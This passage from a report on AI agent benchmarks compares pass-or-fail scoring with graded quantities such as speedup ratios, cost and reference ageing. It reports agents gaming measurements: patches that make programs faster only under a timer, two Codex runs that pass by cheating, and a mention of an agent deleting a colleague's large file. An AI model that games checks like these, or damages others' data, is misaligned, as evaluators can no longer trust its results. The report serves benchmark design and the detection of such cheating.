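| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | pass or fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 4% | pass or fail | 3 | 3 | not available |

On METR's tasks, which underlie its time horizons, few runs beat the human reference. The released scores also stop at that level, so nobody could test the effect of leaving room above it. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) took 75 data-science competitions from Kaggle and counted how often an agent would have won a medal. It used medals because each competition has its own metric, which makes raw scores hard to combine. The medal standard is high, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions, but it still separated the leading agents. Replacing medals with the metrics made the ranking coarser, because a few extreme results blurred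 the differences between agents.

A similar pattern appears in *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary digital work and counts a run as a pass if it scores at least 85%. The best agents pass 55% of the tasks, so the benchmark is far from its ceiling. Moving the pass mark between 75% and 90% barely changes the ranking, which shifts noticeably only at 95%, where 7% of runs pass. Some agents still rank differently by pass rate than by average score. Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol is eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by average score, so a customer who can use only finished work would value it more highly than its average score reflects.

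*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score with no upper limit can still give little weight to results above the reference. It divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, partly because percentages leave little room to compare systems once a benchmark is saturated. An agent that makes a program 1.2 times as fast where the expert made it 5 times as fast scores 0.24. The task scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. Very low scores have very large reciprocals, so they dominate the mean.

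Suppose an agent fails one of ten tasks, and the expert had made that task's program 100 times as fast. A failed patch counts as no speedup, so its ratio is 0.01 and its reciprocal is 100. The harmonic mean then can't exceed 10/100, or 0.1, however fast the agent makes the other nine programs. One failure therefore puts a ceiling on a score whose formula has no upper limit. This helps explain how the best model in Ma and colleagues' comparison could score only 0.225 while more than a third of the runs that Dong and colleagues rescored beat the expert.

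### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Dong and colleagues also looked for discarded quantities in the tests of other agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold. They found no such tests in samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. Most of the tests in those samples check for one correct end state.

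They then re-ran 13 of the 18 tasks, changing the tests only so that they printed the number. Each of four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs in total. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate, and GPT-5.3 Codex did worse.

The tied models differed widely on measurements that the tests normally discard. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, every run by the three models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two. On a task about reconstructing a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference. Of all passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

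These large differences hardly improved the overall ranking. The quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass-or-fail scores separated three. The extra pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose difference disappeared when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs. An agent can be far ahead on one task and behind on the next, and three attempts per task are too few to average this out. The re-run is stronger evidence for publishing the quantity for each task than for a new overall ranking.

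A pass rate also leaves out cost. Six tied agents in the Terminal-Bench top ten differed about sevenfold in how much text they processed per run. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost beside quality and never combining the two into one score. When they did combine them on ALE-Bench, the ranking mostly followed cost, and better contestants tended to rank lower.

### Gaming and ageing references

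An agent can inflate a measured quantity without doing better work. Ma and colleagues found patches that made a program faster only when a timer was running. They added a check that rejects such patches, and they isolated the timed runs so that a program couldn't reuse results from an earlier run. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, two Codex runs passed by cheating.

The graded score raises the reward for this kind of cheating. On a 40-task benchmark, a faked pass adds at most 0.025 to a pass rate, while a faked speedup can add 0.075 to the average clipped log-ratio. Dong and colleagues reply that the acceptance check has to be hard to fool and that any run that fails it should score 0. The quantity can also help expose cheats, since both Codex runs stood out in the printed numbers. But an auditor who looks for extreme results won't catch an agent that fakes a modest improvement.

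References also become less meaningful as technology improves. Chan and colleagues note that agents on MLE-bench often had newer tools than the people who set the medal standards. Imajuku and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their older contests. A score of 1.5 may then reflect a better software library as well as a better agent.

Dong and colleagues propose freezing the baseline and the reference, publishing their date, and measuring both again on the machine that runs the agents. This keeps the scale stable, but a given score can still become easier or harder to reach. Replacing an outdated reference changes every score. If the expert's time in the runtime example fell from 20 seconds to 10, the score of an agent that takes 5 seconds would drop from 2 to 1.33, even though its work had not changed. To link two versions, testers can run a few of the same agents on both. In a trial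 that split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half, running three agents on both was enough to link the halves nearly as accurately as re-running every old model.

### Behaviours with no quantity beyond "fully"

The method needs a quantity that is still meaningful above the reference. An agent can write a faster program than the expert's, but it can't be more honest than an agent that tells the whole truth on every run. Similarly, the CCEI can't extend above 1, because a set of choices with no contradictions can't become more consistent. Dong and colleagues accept this limit. For tests that check only for one correct end state, they offer a better acceptance check and a record of cost, but no measure of quality unless someone restates the task around a quantity. Written work graded with a checklist has neither a firm acceptance check nor a single quantity.

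Indices of harm are better candidates for leaving room above the reference. The price index for collusion already does so, and values above its reference, the monopoly price, still track how much customers overpay. A cheating test could likewise record the damage in each cheating run. The agent that deleted a colleague's 9,100 MB file would then score differently from one that deleted 10 MB, although a cheating rate counts each as one case. The cheating rate would still be necessary, because average damage doesn't show how often an agent cheats.

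For honesty or cooperation, the quantity could be the reward at which an agent starts to lie or defect, and two named older models could supply the baseline and the reference. The log-ratio works only if units don't matter, but Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated, so the tester would have to fix the payoff scale and report it. Some agents may also not lie at any reward in the test, so their results would be censored at the largest one.
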